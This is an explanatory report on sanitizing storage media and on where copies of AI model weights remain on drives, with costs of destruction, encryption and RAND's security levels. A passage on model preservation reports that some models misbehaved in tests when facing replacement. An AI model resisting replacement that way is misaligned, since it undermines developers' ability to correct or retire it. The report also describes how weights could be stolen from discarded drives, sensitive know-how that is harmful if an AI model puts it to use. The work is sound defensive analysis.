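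The amount of data under one key also matters. Most self-encrypting drives use AES in a mode called XTS. Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, explain that the 2025 revision of the XTS standard recommends at most 1 TiB per key and forbids more than 256 TiB. Earlier versions set practically no limit. Their slides call the risk from large drives high, but the usual theory suggests otherwise. It is mainly concerned with accidental matches between 16-byte blocks, which reveal a little about the data. For n blocks, the chance of a match is about n² ÷ 2¹²⁹. At the 256 TiB limit, n is 2⁴⁴, so the chance is

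2⁸⁸ ÷ 2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion.

The new limit is a cheap precaution, and it gives little reason to distrust a drive that somebody has already erased.

### Copies of the key

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so 625 keys would have fit within DOE's old 20 kB limit for contaminated drives. A laboratory that uses cryptographic erase has fewer objects to track, but anyone with access to a key can copy it instantly.

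Organizations also copy keys on purpose, because losing a key by accident means losing the data. They may back up the key or place a copy in escrow with a trusted party. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erase in such cases unless the organization is highly confident about how and where it stored the keys. According to NIST (2025), the final guideline clarifies when keys managed outside the drive are potentially acceptable.

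Software encryption often stores its keys in the file system. Deleting a key file leaves the key on the disk, as with any other file, and a snapshot or nightly backup may preserve another copy. If a laboratory backed up its key server to a tape archive like Livermore's, the key could outlast the computer by decades. A hardware security module, a device designed never to release its keys, makes them much harder to copy. But if the only module fails, every drive that depends on it becomes unreadable.

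### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

Meijer and van Gastel reverse engineered the firmware of several solid-state drives made between 2014 and 2018 to test how well the drives protected their encryption keys. The drives came from three manufacturers that sold roughly 60 percent of solid-state drives in that period. On many models, the researchers could recover all the data without knowing any password or key.

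In one common flaw, the password played no part in the encryption. The drive checked the password before unlocking, but it also stored everything needed to obtain the media key, so an attacker could skip the check by altering the firmware or using a debugging connector. Another flaw came from wear leveling, which spreads writes across a flash chip so that no part wears out early. When an owner first set a password, the drive wrote an encrypted copy of the media key to a new location, but the old unencrypted copy could remain on the chip.

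Meijer and van Gastel partly blame the standards. The older ATA security standard covered only access control and didn't require encryption. The newer one, TCG Opal, requires AES but also many complicated features, and gives manufacturers no guidance on deriving the keys. Its compliance tests check whether a drive responds correctly to commands, so a drive can pass with badly protected keys.

The study is limited evidence against cryptographic erase because its attacks were on drives that still had their keys. A faulty password check doesn't matter once the media key is gone, but it does matter if staff rely on destroying the password, which is all they can do with a failed drive. Wear leveling is a more direct threat because an erase command, like a password change, could leave an old copy of the key on the drive.

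The researchers told the manufacturers about most of the flaws in early 2018 and published them that November. Crucial issued new firmware for all its affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung updated its portable drives but told owners of its other models to install encryption software, and Western Digital released an update for one SanDisk model. CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) recommended software encryption for anyone who couldn't install the patches.

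Microsoft's BitLocker, the encryption software in Windows, was also affected because by default it relied on the drive's own encryption if the drive offered it. Microsoft pointed out that changing this setting did not protect data already on the drive. Seagate said its own drives were safe and cited certification by independent laboratories, which is better evidence than a vendor's claim alone. The affected Crucial and Samsung models were mostly made for personal computers, so the drives in a supercomputer may be more or less secure.

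### Checking that the key is gone

After the erase command runs, staff can check that a known file no longer opens, but a drive that had kept the old key in a hidden location would pass the same test. Wei and colleagues encountered this limit with the one encrypting drive in their sample. Chandramouli and colleagues list what counts as proof of sanitization as an open question for standards.

A drive may also report success without confirming that it overwrote a stored key. In the sample vendor statement by Chandramouli and Hibbard, an imaginary disk finds a defect where it stored a key, tries to rewrite that spot, and reports success if everything else went well. The statement doesn't require the rewrite to work. Chandramouli and Hibbard want vendors to disclose such behavior, so an owner who reads the statement can at least ask about it.

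Newer designs may reduce the risk. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has a key-management specification called L.O.C.K. that includes sanitization by fuses, which are parts of a chip that can change only once. If the key depends on a fuse, changing the fuse should make any old copies of the key left on the flash useless.

### NIST's conditions and NSA's manual

Besides the conditions on early data and backup keys, Chandramouli and Hibbard require the owner to know where the drive stores its keys and to be able to sanitize those areas with a method that suits the medium. The owner must also be able to identify the right command, since a drive with several media keys may need more than one. Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under the government standard FIPS 140. Owners should ask the vendor how random the keys are, because a weak random number generator can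 make a 256-bit key easy to guess. According to BitRaser, the final version also requires detailed records of each erase.

These conditions apply to ordinary government and commercial systems. NIST's guidelines don't cover national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so the guidelines don't authorize a weapons laboratory to release a classified drive. The 2015 national security glossary defines cryptographic erase as a method of sanitization, but that definition doesn't authorize anyone to use it.

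NSA's manual refers readers to product lists, updated quarterly, for additional ways to sanitize each kind of device, and NSA invites questions about devices the manual doesn't cover. A laboratory that wanted to use cryptographic erase would have to start with those lists or a question to NSA, but NSA's definition of sanitization, which requires the device to stop working, would be a serious obstacle.

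At least one vendor has asked NSA to change its rules. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization*, an undated white paper, proposes letting staff erase a drive and then scan every block with the company's own tool instead of destroying the drive. Cigent says it anonymously hired several data recovery companies to attack erased drives, and that none recovered any user data. However, Cigent sells the tool and is reporting its own test, and the scan relies on the drive's firmware. Cigent still recommends erasing, checking, and then destroying a drive that is leaving service.

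Cigent also says its drives are on an NSA list of commercial products for protecting stored classified data. The program behind that list generally requires two independent layers of encryption, so a flaw in one layer doesn't expose the data. Two layers would also make cryptographic erase more reliable, because the computer's layer of encryption would still protect the data if the drive failed to destroy its own key.

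### The case for reusing drives

Chandramouli and colleagues describe destruction as the most certain method but also as expensive and wasteful, and they report that many organizations are becoming less willing to use it. Oak Ridge, for example, turned Alpine's 32,494 unclassified drives into about 20 tons of scrap. If 90 percent of the drives still worked and each could have sold for $50, the laboratory gave up

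32,494 × 0.9 × $50 ≈ $1.5 million.

Both assumptions are guesses, and the laboratory would also have had to test, pack and ship the drives. Cryptographic erase would have removed one large cost, because staff could have sent the command to thousands of drives at once without removing them from their racks.

Reuse makes less sense for very old disks. Sequoia's 23,040 disks held 69 PB, which 3,456 disks of 20 TB could store instead. At 8 watts per disk, the old set would use about 157 kilowatts more. Over a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is

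157 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.07 ≈ $96,000.

Newer drives are better candidates, particularly solid-state drives and disks that staff replaced early because others from the same batch had failed. Cigent cites forecasts that the cost of making storage devices would rise 50 percent in 2025, though it has a financial interest in expensive drives.

Whether reuse is worthwhile depends mostly on what a leak would cost. Suppose reuse saves $100 per drive. If a leaked drive of business records would do $10,000 of damage, reuse pays as long as fewer than one drive in a hundred leaks. Drives that meet NIST's conditions probably leak much less often than that. If a leaked drive of weapon data would do $1 billion of damage, the limit is one in ten million, and nobody has tested self-encrypting drives well enough to show that they leak so rarely.

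A weapons laboratory can still use cryptographic erase before physically destroying its drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest a similar step for office drives, which staff could erase at the user's desk before sending them away for sanitization. On a supercomputer, cryptographic erase would protect working drives during the weeks they spend in bins and storerooms, at almost no cost. Staff would still have to track every serial number until the drives were destroyed.

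## Where copies of AI model weights remain on hardware

An AI developer that wanted to track its drives as closely as a weapons laboratory does would first have to identify which ones had held the model's weights. Training and running a large model can take thousands of servers, and software repeatedly copies the weights between them so that work can resume quickly after a failure and new servers can start without a long wait. Some of these copies disappear when the power goes off, while others stay on drives for years.

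### How much space the weights take up

A convenient example is a model from the French company Mistral, whose size is public. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion parameters. The company published the weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so nobody has to steal them, but a secret model of the same size would take up the same space. At 2 bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take

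1.05 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2.1 TB.

A checkpoint made during training is much larger because it includes the optimizer's state. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, an account of the checkpointing software at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, list what this state contains with Adam, a common optimizer. There is a 32-bit copy of every parameter, plus two running averages that guide its adjustment. At 4 bytes for each of these three numbers, the total is 14 bytes per parameter, and a checkpoint takes

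1.05 × 10¹² × 14 bytes = 14.7 TB.

The exact size of a checkpoint depends on the training software. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, or 14 bytes per parameter. Lockwood, in *Storage for LLM training*, suggests 16 bytes per parameter, which would be 16.8 TB for a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, puts the checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state, though its *Benchmark Suite Results* gives 18 TB.

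One of the 10 TB disks that Oak Ridge shredded could hold four complete copies of Mistral's weights, but a full checkpoint, which also includes the optimizer's averages, would need two disks. Flash drives can be larger. StorageReview's *Scaling AI Checkpoints* tested a 61.44 TB drive, which could hold 29 copies of the weights or four full checkpoints. Running the model doesn't require the optimizer's averages, so the size of the weights alone is the better guide to what a thief needs.

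### From the accelerators to the drives

During training, most copies of the weights are in the accelerators' memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 GPUs. In one configuration, the GPUs formed 128 groups that processed different data in parallel. Each group worked with its own copy of the weights during a training step, and each of its 128 GPUs held a slice. The cluster could therefore contain 128 copies at once, all in volatile memory. Lockwood (2025) points out in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* that only one copy has to be saved to storage, because the copies are identical.

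To save a checkpoint, a server usually first copies its slice from the GPUs to main memory. Training can then continue while other software writes the slice to a drive. *Checkmate* (2025) calls this method "copy-persist". The copy can remain in main memory after the write finishes. In the 504-GPU run that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes, the software reserved a buffer in each server's memory at the start and reused it for every save, so each slice stayed there until the next save replaced it.

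This buffer is also volatile, but if memory runs short, Linux can move some of the buffer's contents to a swap area on a drive, where they survive a power cut. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) locks, or "pins", the buffer in memory to speed up copying from the GPUs. This also keeps the contents out of swap, because Linux doesn't swap out pinned memory.

Some systems keep whole checkpoints in memory. *Checkmate* mentions Gemini, which saves them in the memory of other servers in the cluster because drives are slow. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both memory and remote storage. Small checkpoints, which record only recent changes, stay in the memory of the same server and its neighbors, while full checkpoints go to remote storage less urgently. Engineers built these systems for speed, but if the systems also write to drives less often, there is less to destroy.

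Copies last longer on the flash drives inside the training servers. Lockwood writes that most such servers have 4 to 8 of these drives. He analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs on storage made by his employer, VAST Data, and concluded that developers write frequent checkpoints to the local drives and copy only some of them to shared storage. VAST can't observe the training servers, so he inferred the local copies from how seldom checkpoints reached its own equipment. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) confirms the use of local drives in one recent run, which saved its full checkpoint only to the training server's own flash drives. The save took about 70 seconds, "at the price of losing the checkpoint if the node is replaced".

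In that case the training run can no longer use the checkpoint, but it is still on the drives of the server that left the run. Those drives can hold a large part of the model. Each server in that run held about 940 GiB of parameters and optimizer state, while the complete model in a 16-bit format took 225 GiB. In bigger runs each server's share is smaller. In MLCommons' benchmark for a trillion-parameter model, eight processes (roughly one server's worth) write 144 GB, about 1 percent of the checkpoint.

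Copies that have to survive the loss of a server go to a shared file system. Meta's file system had 240 PB of capacity across 7,500 servers with flash drives. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek's cluster split each checkpoint into chunks and wrote them to its shared file system, typically every five minutes. The weapons laboratories may also need to store files like these, since LLNL's benchmark suite includes writing checkpoints for a 405-billion-parameter model.

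### How many checkpoints a training run leaves behind

A training run can produce thousands of checkpoints. MLCommons uses a model of failure rates to estimate that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators should save one every 9.3 minutes to limit the work lost in a failure, and a cluster of 100,000 should save one every 1.5 minutes. At that rate, the larger cluster would write more than 14 PB a day when training a model with a trillion parameters. In practice, shared storage receives fewer checkpoints. In one run Lockwood describes, for a model with 800 billion parameters, it received one every 40 minutes.

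His totals work out at an average of

85,000 ÷ 40 = 2,125 checkpoints per run.

If a developer of a model as large as Mistral's kept that many, they would take up about 31 PB, or 3,100 disks of 10 TB. That is only an eighth of the storage Meta had in 2024. The weights alone would take up 4.5 PB.

Developers differ in how many checkpoints they keep. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that its project saved 360 checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter model. ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files "for traceability", according to Wan and colleagues. Its storage system writes new checkpoints to flash drives, where evaluation jobs soon fetch them. After a set time, the system moves them to hard disks and updates the file paths, so users notice no difference.

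Moving a file between drives means copying it and then deleting the original, so one checkpoint at ByteDance may leave readable data on two sets of drives. There could be more copies because HDFS, the file system ByteDance uses, normally stores each block on three servers, though ByteDance's modified version may use a different number. Backups add further copies on a separate schedule.

Other jobs then fetch the checkpoints. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted the times that jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different number or layout of GPUs:

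| Purpose | Times in six months |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | 19,844 |
| Starting a later stage of training, such as fine-tuning | 13,080 |
| Resuming an interrupted run | 1,870 |

That is about 190 a day, across text, image and video models. Each one put weights into the memory of another group of machines but didn't necessarily leave another copy on a drive. ByteDance used to run a separate job that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new file. ByteCheckpoint rearranges the data while loading them, so it doesn't need the extra file. A fine-tuning job still produces its own weights and checkpoints, which can be as sensitive as the originals.

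### Copies on the servers that run the model

Once training ends, a developer usually puts the finished weights in object storage, which stores whole files under unique names and protects them against drive failures with replicas or parity. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, repeatedly fetch the weights from there. *FlashBoot* (2026) lists four occasions when they do: the first deployment, a rise in demand, recovery from a fault, and the next request after an operator has unloaded an idle model.

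Fetching the weights each time is slow, which gives operators a reason to keep copies nearby. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) considers eight instances of a 671 GB model that load from object storage at a combined 2.5 GB per second. Eight instances of a 2.1 TB model would need

8 × 2,100 GB ÷ 2.5 GB/s = 6,720 seconds, or almost two hours.

Huawei's system caches blocks of the model in DRAM or on flash drives that many servers share. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar system and notes that a cache on one server may not help instances on other servers. An operator without a shared cache may have to put a complete copy on each server. A new server can also get the weights from one that is already running the model, as *TensorCast* (2026) describes, in which case the weights may never be written to the new server's drives.

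Inference servers are a bigger disposal problem than most training servers because each can hold the entire model. All the examples in the Mistral Large 4 documentation use eight GPUs, the number in one of Meta's training servers. If an operator runs 500 inference servers of this size and each caches the model on its own drives, there are 500 complete copies.

Those copies may also be smaller than 2.1 TB, because operators often quantize weights (store each number with fewer bits). At 4 bits per number, Mistral's weights would take about 525 GB, plus a little for scaling factors. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to the previous model, recommends a 4-bit version because it performs similarly to the 8-bit one, except on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens (pieces of text). *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that even heavily compressed weights can regain performance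 with fine-tuning.

| Location | Typical contents | How long the data last |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | A slice of the model on each accelerator | Until the power goes off |
| Main memory | A slice or a cached model | Until something overwrites it or the power goes off |
| Flash in a training server | That server's share of recent checkpoints | Until later data replace them |
| Shared file system | Full checkpoints, spread over many drives | Days to years, depending on the developer |
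| Object storage and backups | Finished models and important checkpoints | Until the developer deletes them, and on the drives for longer |
| Flash in an inference server | Often a complete model | Until later data replace it, sometimes only after retirement |

### What a fragment is worth

A drive from a shared file system normally contains only part of a model. Suppose the system spreads the 2.1 TB of weights evenly over 100 drives without replicas. Each drive then holds

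2.1 TB ÷ 100 = 21 GB,

which is 10.5 billion parameters, or 1 percent of the model. By volume this is enormous. But a fragment of a weapons report can reveal a secret by itself, whereas 1 percent of a model's weights almost certainly can't answer a question. The model passes each input through all its layers in turn, and most of the numbers in every layer would be missing. Mistral Large 4 uses only some of its parameters at each step, but those still amount to 52 billion, five times as many as the fragment has.

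The fragment may also lack the information needed to interpret it. ByteCheckpoint stores the numbers separately from the descriptions of each piece, which include its position in the model, and collects all the descriptions in one file. Fire-Flyer's software also records where each block of numbers is in a checkpoint. If this information is on another drive, the fragment is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Someone who already knew the model's structure might still recognize parts of it.

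No one seems to have published a test of how much of a large model someone could use from a random fraction of its weights. Work on quantization doesn't answer this question, because a quantized model has an approximate value for every parameter, while a fragment has exact values for a few parameters and none for the rest.

Striping protects the weights less well if an attacker gets many of the drives. An attacker with 50 of 100 drives would have half the weights if the system kept no replicas. If it stored three copies of each chunk on different drives chosen at random, the attacker would have about 88 percent, because a chunk is missing only when all three copies are on the other 50 drives.

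Old checkpoints can have a similar effect on a single drive. If the file system chooses new drives at random for each chunk of each checkpoint, a drive gets a different 1 percent every time. After 100 checkpoints, the share of the model's positions that have appeared on it at least once is about

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The 100 fragments would take up 2.1 TB, which fits easily on a 10 TB disk. They would come from different moments in training, so a model pieced together from them might work badly or not at all. Real systems may also place chunks less randomly. The estimate is still a reason not to treat a drive as harmless just because it held 1 percent of any one checkpoint.

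An inference server gives much less protection of this kind. NVIDIA's *E1.S NVMe Data Drive Replacement*, a service guide for its DGX B300 server, uses a 3.84 TB drive as its example, which could hold the full 2.1 TB of weights or seven copies of the 4-bit version. The guide includes instructions for rebuilding a RAID volume after replacing a drive, so the server may split files among several drives. With eight drives and no parity, each would still hold an eighth of the model, or about 260 GB.

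### Which parts leave with data on them

Most of the parts that interrupt a training run lose their data when the power is cut. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, but only 3 to flash drives. These figures are not a count of discarded parts, because a GPU may work again after a restart, and a drive can fail in a storage server without stopping the run. They do suggest that most failed hardware no longer holds weights when it reaches the vendor. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's refusal to let new customers keep failed GPUs is therefore only a small concern for the security of weights.

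Failed flash drives are the main exception, because the usual warranty exchange sends them to the vendor. NVIDIA's overview for the DGX B300 has eight steps, ending with the return of the failed drive, and none of them is to erase it. NVIDIA's *M.2 NVMe Boot Drive Replacement* also includes an instruction to return failed drives that hold the operating system, with a note that customers who bought a media retention policy might be able to keep them. Media retention is an optional extra in NVIDIA's support plans, so a developer that accepts the standard terms could be sending parts of its model to the vendor. For an older server, the DGX A100, NVIDIA let customers keep failed flash drives only if they also had an active support contract.

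When an operator retires or resells a whole server with the drives still inside, whoever receives it gets the model files the operator last cached, and perhaps some deleted ones. If the operator removes the drives and the server stays without power for an hour, practically no weights are left. The firmware chips on the boards keep their contents without power, but a 2.1 TB set of weights would fill more than 30,000 chips of 64 MB. An operator can therefore sell the accelerators, often the most valuable parts, and keep only the drives.

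A developer may not own the drives. All 40 training runs in Lockwood's survey took place at cloud providers. When a provider replaces a faulty server during a run, it may repair the old one and assign it to another customer, or retire it years later. The developer doesn't have the drives' serial numbers and may never learn that they held part of a checkpoint, so it depends on the provider to erase or destroy them.

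## Whether AI developers should destroy media as weapons laboratories do

The large cloud providers already have rules for retiring the drives they rent to AI developers, though these rules are looser than the weapons laboratories'. According to *Data Center Controls* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the company treats any device that has stored customer data as critical. It keeps the device under its control until staff have decommissioned it with techniques from NIST's sanitization guideline. This rule covers a developer's model weights because they are customer data. AWS also records the owner, location and status of its equipment, and outside auditors may test how it disposes of media.

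AWS says it eventually destroys its devices but doesn't specify which of NIST's techniques it uses. NIST's guideline gives organizations a lot of choice. In it, Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and some of the techniques, such as overwriting, leave a drive in working order.

Google gives more detail in a security overview last updated in June 2024. It tracks each drive throughout its life and encrypts data before writing it to the drive. Before a retired drive leaves Google's custody, staff clean it in several steps with two independent checks. If a drive fails, they shred it on site. An undated Google white paper describes the cleaning as overwriting with zeros. Drives that staff can't erase go through a crusher and then a shredder. Google stores its own data on the same infrastructure as its customers' data,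 so the procedure probably also covers the weights of Google's AI models.

The providers and the laboratories therefore treat failed drives much alike, but they differ over working ones. A drive that passes Google's checks can leave the building intact, whereas a weapons laboratory has to destroy a classified drive before it leaves.

### What the security standards ask for

AI developers publish frameworks that tie their security measures to how dangerous a model is. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples. It found that such frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures, which would include any rule on drives. The frameworks may have changed since then.

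RAND tried to fill the gap with five security levels, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect retired drives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt stored weights with at least 128-bit encryption |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Use 256-bit encryption and a key management system |
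| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Follow NIST SP 800-171; store weights on dedicated devices |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Meet FedRAMP High, a US standard for cloud services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Match the protection of Top Secret intelligence |

The only explicit disposal rule in these levels is that staff must shred work-related printouts at level 2. RAND has no matching rule for drives and leaves them to the outside standards it cites. At about 3,000 characters per page, a 3.84 TB drive can hold up to 1.3 billion pages. Requirement 3.8.3 of NIST SP 800-171 is to sanitize or destroy media before disposal or reuse. A checklist for this requirement from the compliance company iCompaas accepts erasure, encryption or destruction.

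Other rules at the higher levels restrict disposal indirectly. Level 3 bars third-party services from access to the weights, so a developer that returns a failed, unencrypted drive to the vendor has probably broken that rule. One option at level 5 is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 GB may leave each month in any form. Removing a single drive that held an eighth of a 2.1 TB model would use more than five months' allowance. Several people would also have to approve the removal of any hard drive. In practice, staff would have to destroy drives inside the isolated area, much as a weapons laboratory does. RAND believed nobody could yet achieve level 5.

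More recent NSA-led guidance on AI data also cites NIST's sanitization guideline for retired storage, according to Verity Systems, which sells destruction machines and so has a commercial interest in the subject. For unclassified systems, NSA therefore appears to accept methods that leave a drive working.

### The case for copying the laboratories

According to RAND, storage discarded without being wiped or shredded gives an attacker an "easy and low-risk opportunity". The two examples under that heading involve people who planted devices on computers still in use, so they are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights from a discarded drive. The opportunity still exists, because a drive from an inference server can hold a complete model, which a buyer could read at home.

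The theft would also bypass the defenses that developers are building into their networks. Large models are easier to protect on a network than small files, because copying terabytes takes time and shows up in the traffic. One of RAND's suggestions for level 3 is a server that lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns only 400 kB an hour. At that rate, copying a 2.1 TB model would take

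2.1 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 5.25 million hours, or about 600 years.

A technician could carry a model's weights out on a discarded drive in a pocket. At security level 3, RAND would let only 20 people copy the weights, but anyone who handles unencrypted drives at disposal gets a copy too. Discarded drives also become more attractive to thieves as a developer improves its network security.

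Destruction is also fairly cheap. Take a training cluster with 16,384 GPUs, like the one Meta used for Llama 3. At eight GPUs and eight flash drives per server, it has 2,048 servers and 16,384 drives. Suppose two people spend ten minutes on each drive to remove it, record its serial number and watch its destruction, at $60 an hour each. That is $20 of labor. If the drive could otherwise have sold for $300, the total is

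16,384 × $320 ≈ $5.2 million.

If the servers cost $250,000 each, or $512 million altogether, destroying their drives adds about 1 percent to that cost. For comparison, RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a cluster can train several models over its life.

Destroying shared storage could cost more. If Meta's 240 PB file system used 3.84 TB drives, it would have 62,500 of them. That would add $20 million and bring the total to about 5 percent of the price of the servers. Nearly all of the total is lost resale value. Labor for both sets of drives would be only $1.6 million, although a shredder and its upkeep would add something. Old drives may sell for much less than $300 each, which would lower the cost of destroying them.

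Keeping failed drives is a smaller expense. At an annual failure rate of 1 percent, the training servers would lose 164 drives a year. If the developer had to buy replacements at $1,000 each, it would pay about $164,000 a year.

### How quickly weights lose their value

Restricted Data can stay secret for many decades, but the commercial value of a model's weights may last only months. If openly published models catch up with the best secret ones after about four months, a thief who found a year-old model on a discarded drive would gain little that he couldn't download legally.

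This objection is mistaken because an old drive can hold new data. An operator may load its newest model onto a five-year-old inference server in the week before retiring it. A drive that fails during training is worse, because it may contain part of an unreleased model. Some models could also stay dangerous for longer than four months if nobody publishes one with the same capabilities.

A developer could take advantage of the decay by locking retired drives away for a year before selling them. The drives would lose some resale value, and someone would have to guard and count them.

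Weights become obsolete quickly, which is a better argument against grinding hard disks to the finest size. At the microscope speed assumed earlier for a 2 mm fragment, scanning one side of a square inch of platter would take more than 120 years. Even a well-equipped thief would probably recover only a small part of an obsolete model. Strips the size that Oak Ridge's shredder produced would therefore be good enough for a developer's hard disks.

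Cutting an AI developer's flash drives into strips a few inches long wouldn't be enough, and these are the drives most likely to hold a complete model. A strip that size can carry whole memory chips, and Wei and colleagues read such chips with a $1,000 device. A developer that destroys flash drives needs a machine that breaks every chip, as the weapons laboratories do.

### Easier ways to steal a model

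A thief might find it easier to bribe an employee or break into the network than to wait for the right drive to reach a scrap dealer. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed much more about physical attacks. RAND reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 published US data breaches involved some physical element, but most of those breaches probably had nothing to do with AI, and the figure covers much more than disposal.

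A company that still lets employees keep weights on their laptops should fix that first, but RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Destroying media also takes very little away from other security work. Limiting researchers' access to the weights slows them down every day, whereas destroying a retired drive only prevents its resale.

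Disposal rules also help protect against theft by insiders. An employee who wants to steal weights may find it safer to mark a working drive as failed and take it home than to copy files on a monitored network. Checking drives' serial numbers against a list before destruction would reveal the missing drive, as long as someone else keeps the list.

### Encryption and rented hardware

Encryption is the most serious alternative to destruction, if the key is never stored on the drive. It suits model weights well because a developer needs the cipher to hold for a few years, not the decades a weapons laboratory needs.

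RAND's warning that encryption alone can't keep out an attacker with physical access matters little for disposal, unless the thief already has the key. The warning concerns an attacker who plants a device in a machine still in service to capture the key when a legitimate user next logs in, and nobody will log in to a drive that has left the building for good.

Making sure the encryption covers every copy is harder. RAND's rules for level 2 require developers to encrypt stored weights, and to either prevent untracked copies on the internal network or regularly search for them. A training program may write a checkpoint to a local drive without anyone thinking of it as storing the weights. Encrypting the whole drive from its first day solves this, because the server then encrypts everything programs write to it.

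The extra processing for encryption should be manageable. The training servers described in *FlashNext-RL* each saved about 940 GiB in 70 seconds, or roughly 14 GB per second. If one processor core can encrypt 3 GB per second, five cores per server could keep up.

Encryption also answers much of the objection that a developer can't destroy hardware it doesn't own. When a customer deletes data from AWS, the company marks the storage blocks as unallocated and keeps using the disks, according to *Decommission Data and Media Securely*, a checklist that the security company Tenable based on AWS's advice and has since deprecated. The checklist recommends that customers who need more control encrypt their data with keys they keep outside the cloud. They can then delete the keys without touching the disks.

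A cloud customer still has to trust the provider with the key, because the rented server holds it in memory while reading the weights, and someone who controls the server might copy it. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the key and the decrypted data in a protected area that the machine's other software can't read. The GPU versions that RAND examined in 2024 didn't protect against physical attacks. Destroying the drives later wouldn't help, because a provider's employee who can take the key from a running server can probably take the weights as well.

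A developer that rents thousands of servers could also negotiate. The weapons laboratories don't make their own drives either, but their draft terms for new clusters let them keep any failed part that could hold data. The developer could ask for the same right, or for each drive's serial number and proof of its destruction. The provider would pass on the cost, but judging by the estimate above, it would probably be small compared with the rent. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet its level 4 at all, partly because that level requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

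### Promises to preserve old models

Some developers have reasons to keep their weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Its most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

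Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no similar steps at other AI labs.

Anthropic's promise is compatible with destroying drives, because it covers model weights and not the hardware they are stored on. Livermore treats weapons data the same way, keeping results on tape indefinitely and destroying the disks. Anthropic's promise also doesn't mention checkpoints from the middle of training, so a developer could keep the final checkpoint of each run and erase the rest.

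Preservation makes media disposal harder because the archive needs new drives or tapes every decade or so, and each move leaves old media that hold every model the company has released. It also conflicts with one of RAND's rules for level 5, that nobody may keep a way to recover a lost key. A company that lost the only key to an archived model would break its promise to preserve the model, but keeping spare keys would give it more to guard. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it stores the weights or what it does with retired media.

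### Which drives count as having held weights

A weapons laboratory treats every medium in a classified system as classified, so staff need to know only which drives belonged to the system, not where a particular file went. The rule is wasteful, since many of the drives may hold nothing important, but it works even if a program made copies that nobody knew about.

A commercial cluster often runs many users' jobs at once. Google distributes its own and its customers' data across tens of thousands of similar machines, and normally doesn't assign a customer to particular machines. If a single checkpoint were spread across such a system, the laboratories' rule would require destroying an enormous number of drives, most of which hold other people's email and photographs. The operator can avoid this by tracking each copy of the weights and destroying only the drives that held one.

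To track drives that hold model weights, developers must decide how much of a model counts. RAND thought it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights needs protection, but suggested that 25 percent might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers who limit how much data can leave a server to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size. Applied to drives, that limit would be 210 GB for a 2.1 TB model. A drive with an eighth of the model would exceed it, while one with 1 percent, or 21 GB, would be well under.

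Someone would still have to add up what each drive had held over the years. Ten 21 GB pieces, each from a different checkpoint, would reach the limit, although they would be less useful than 210 GB from a single checkpoint. The Department of Energy's old 20 kB rule for contaminated office drives caused the same problem.

Tracking errors can easily cost more than the drives that tracking saves. Suppose 30 percent of the 16,384 drives in the training cluster have held weights, and staff destroy only those. That spares 11,469 drives and saves about $3.7 million at $320 each. If the records miss 1 percent of the drives that held weights, 49 readable drives leave the site, and the developer has saved about $75,000 for each. If one in a thousand of those drives reaches someone who can use it, the saving is worthwhile only if a theft would do less than $75 million of damage, which is close to the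 reported cost of training GPT-4. This calculation also leaves out the cost of tracking.

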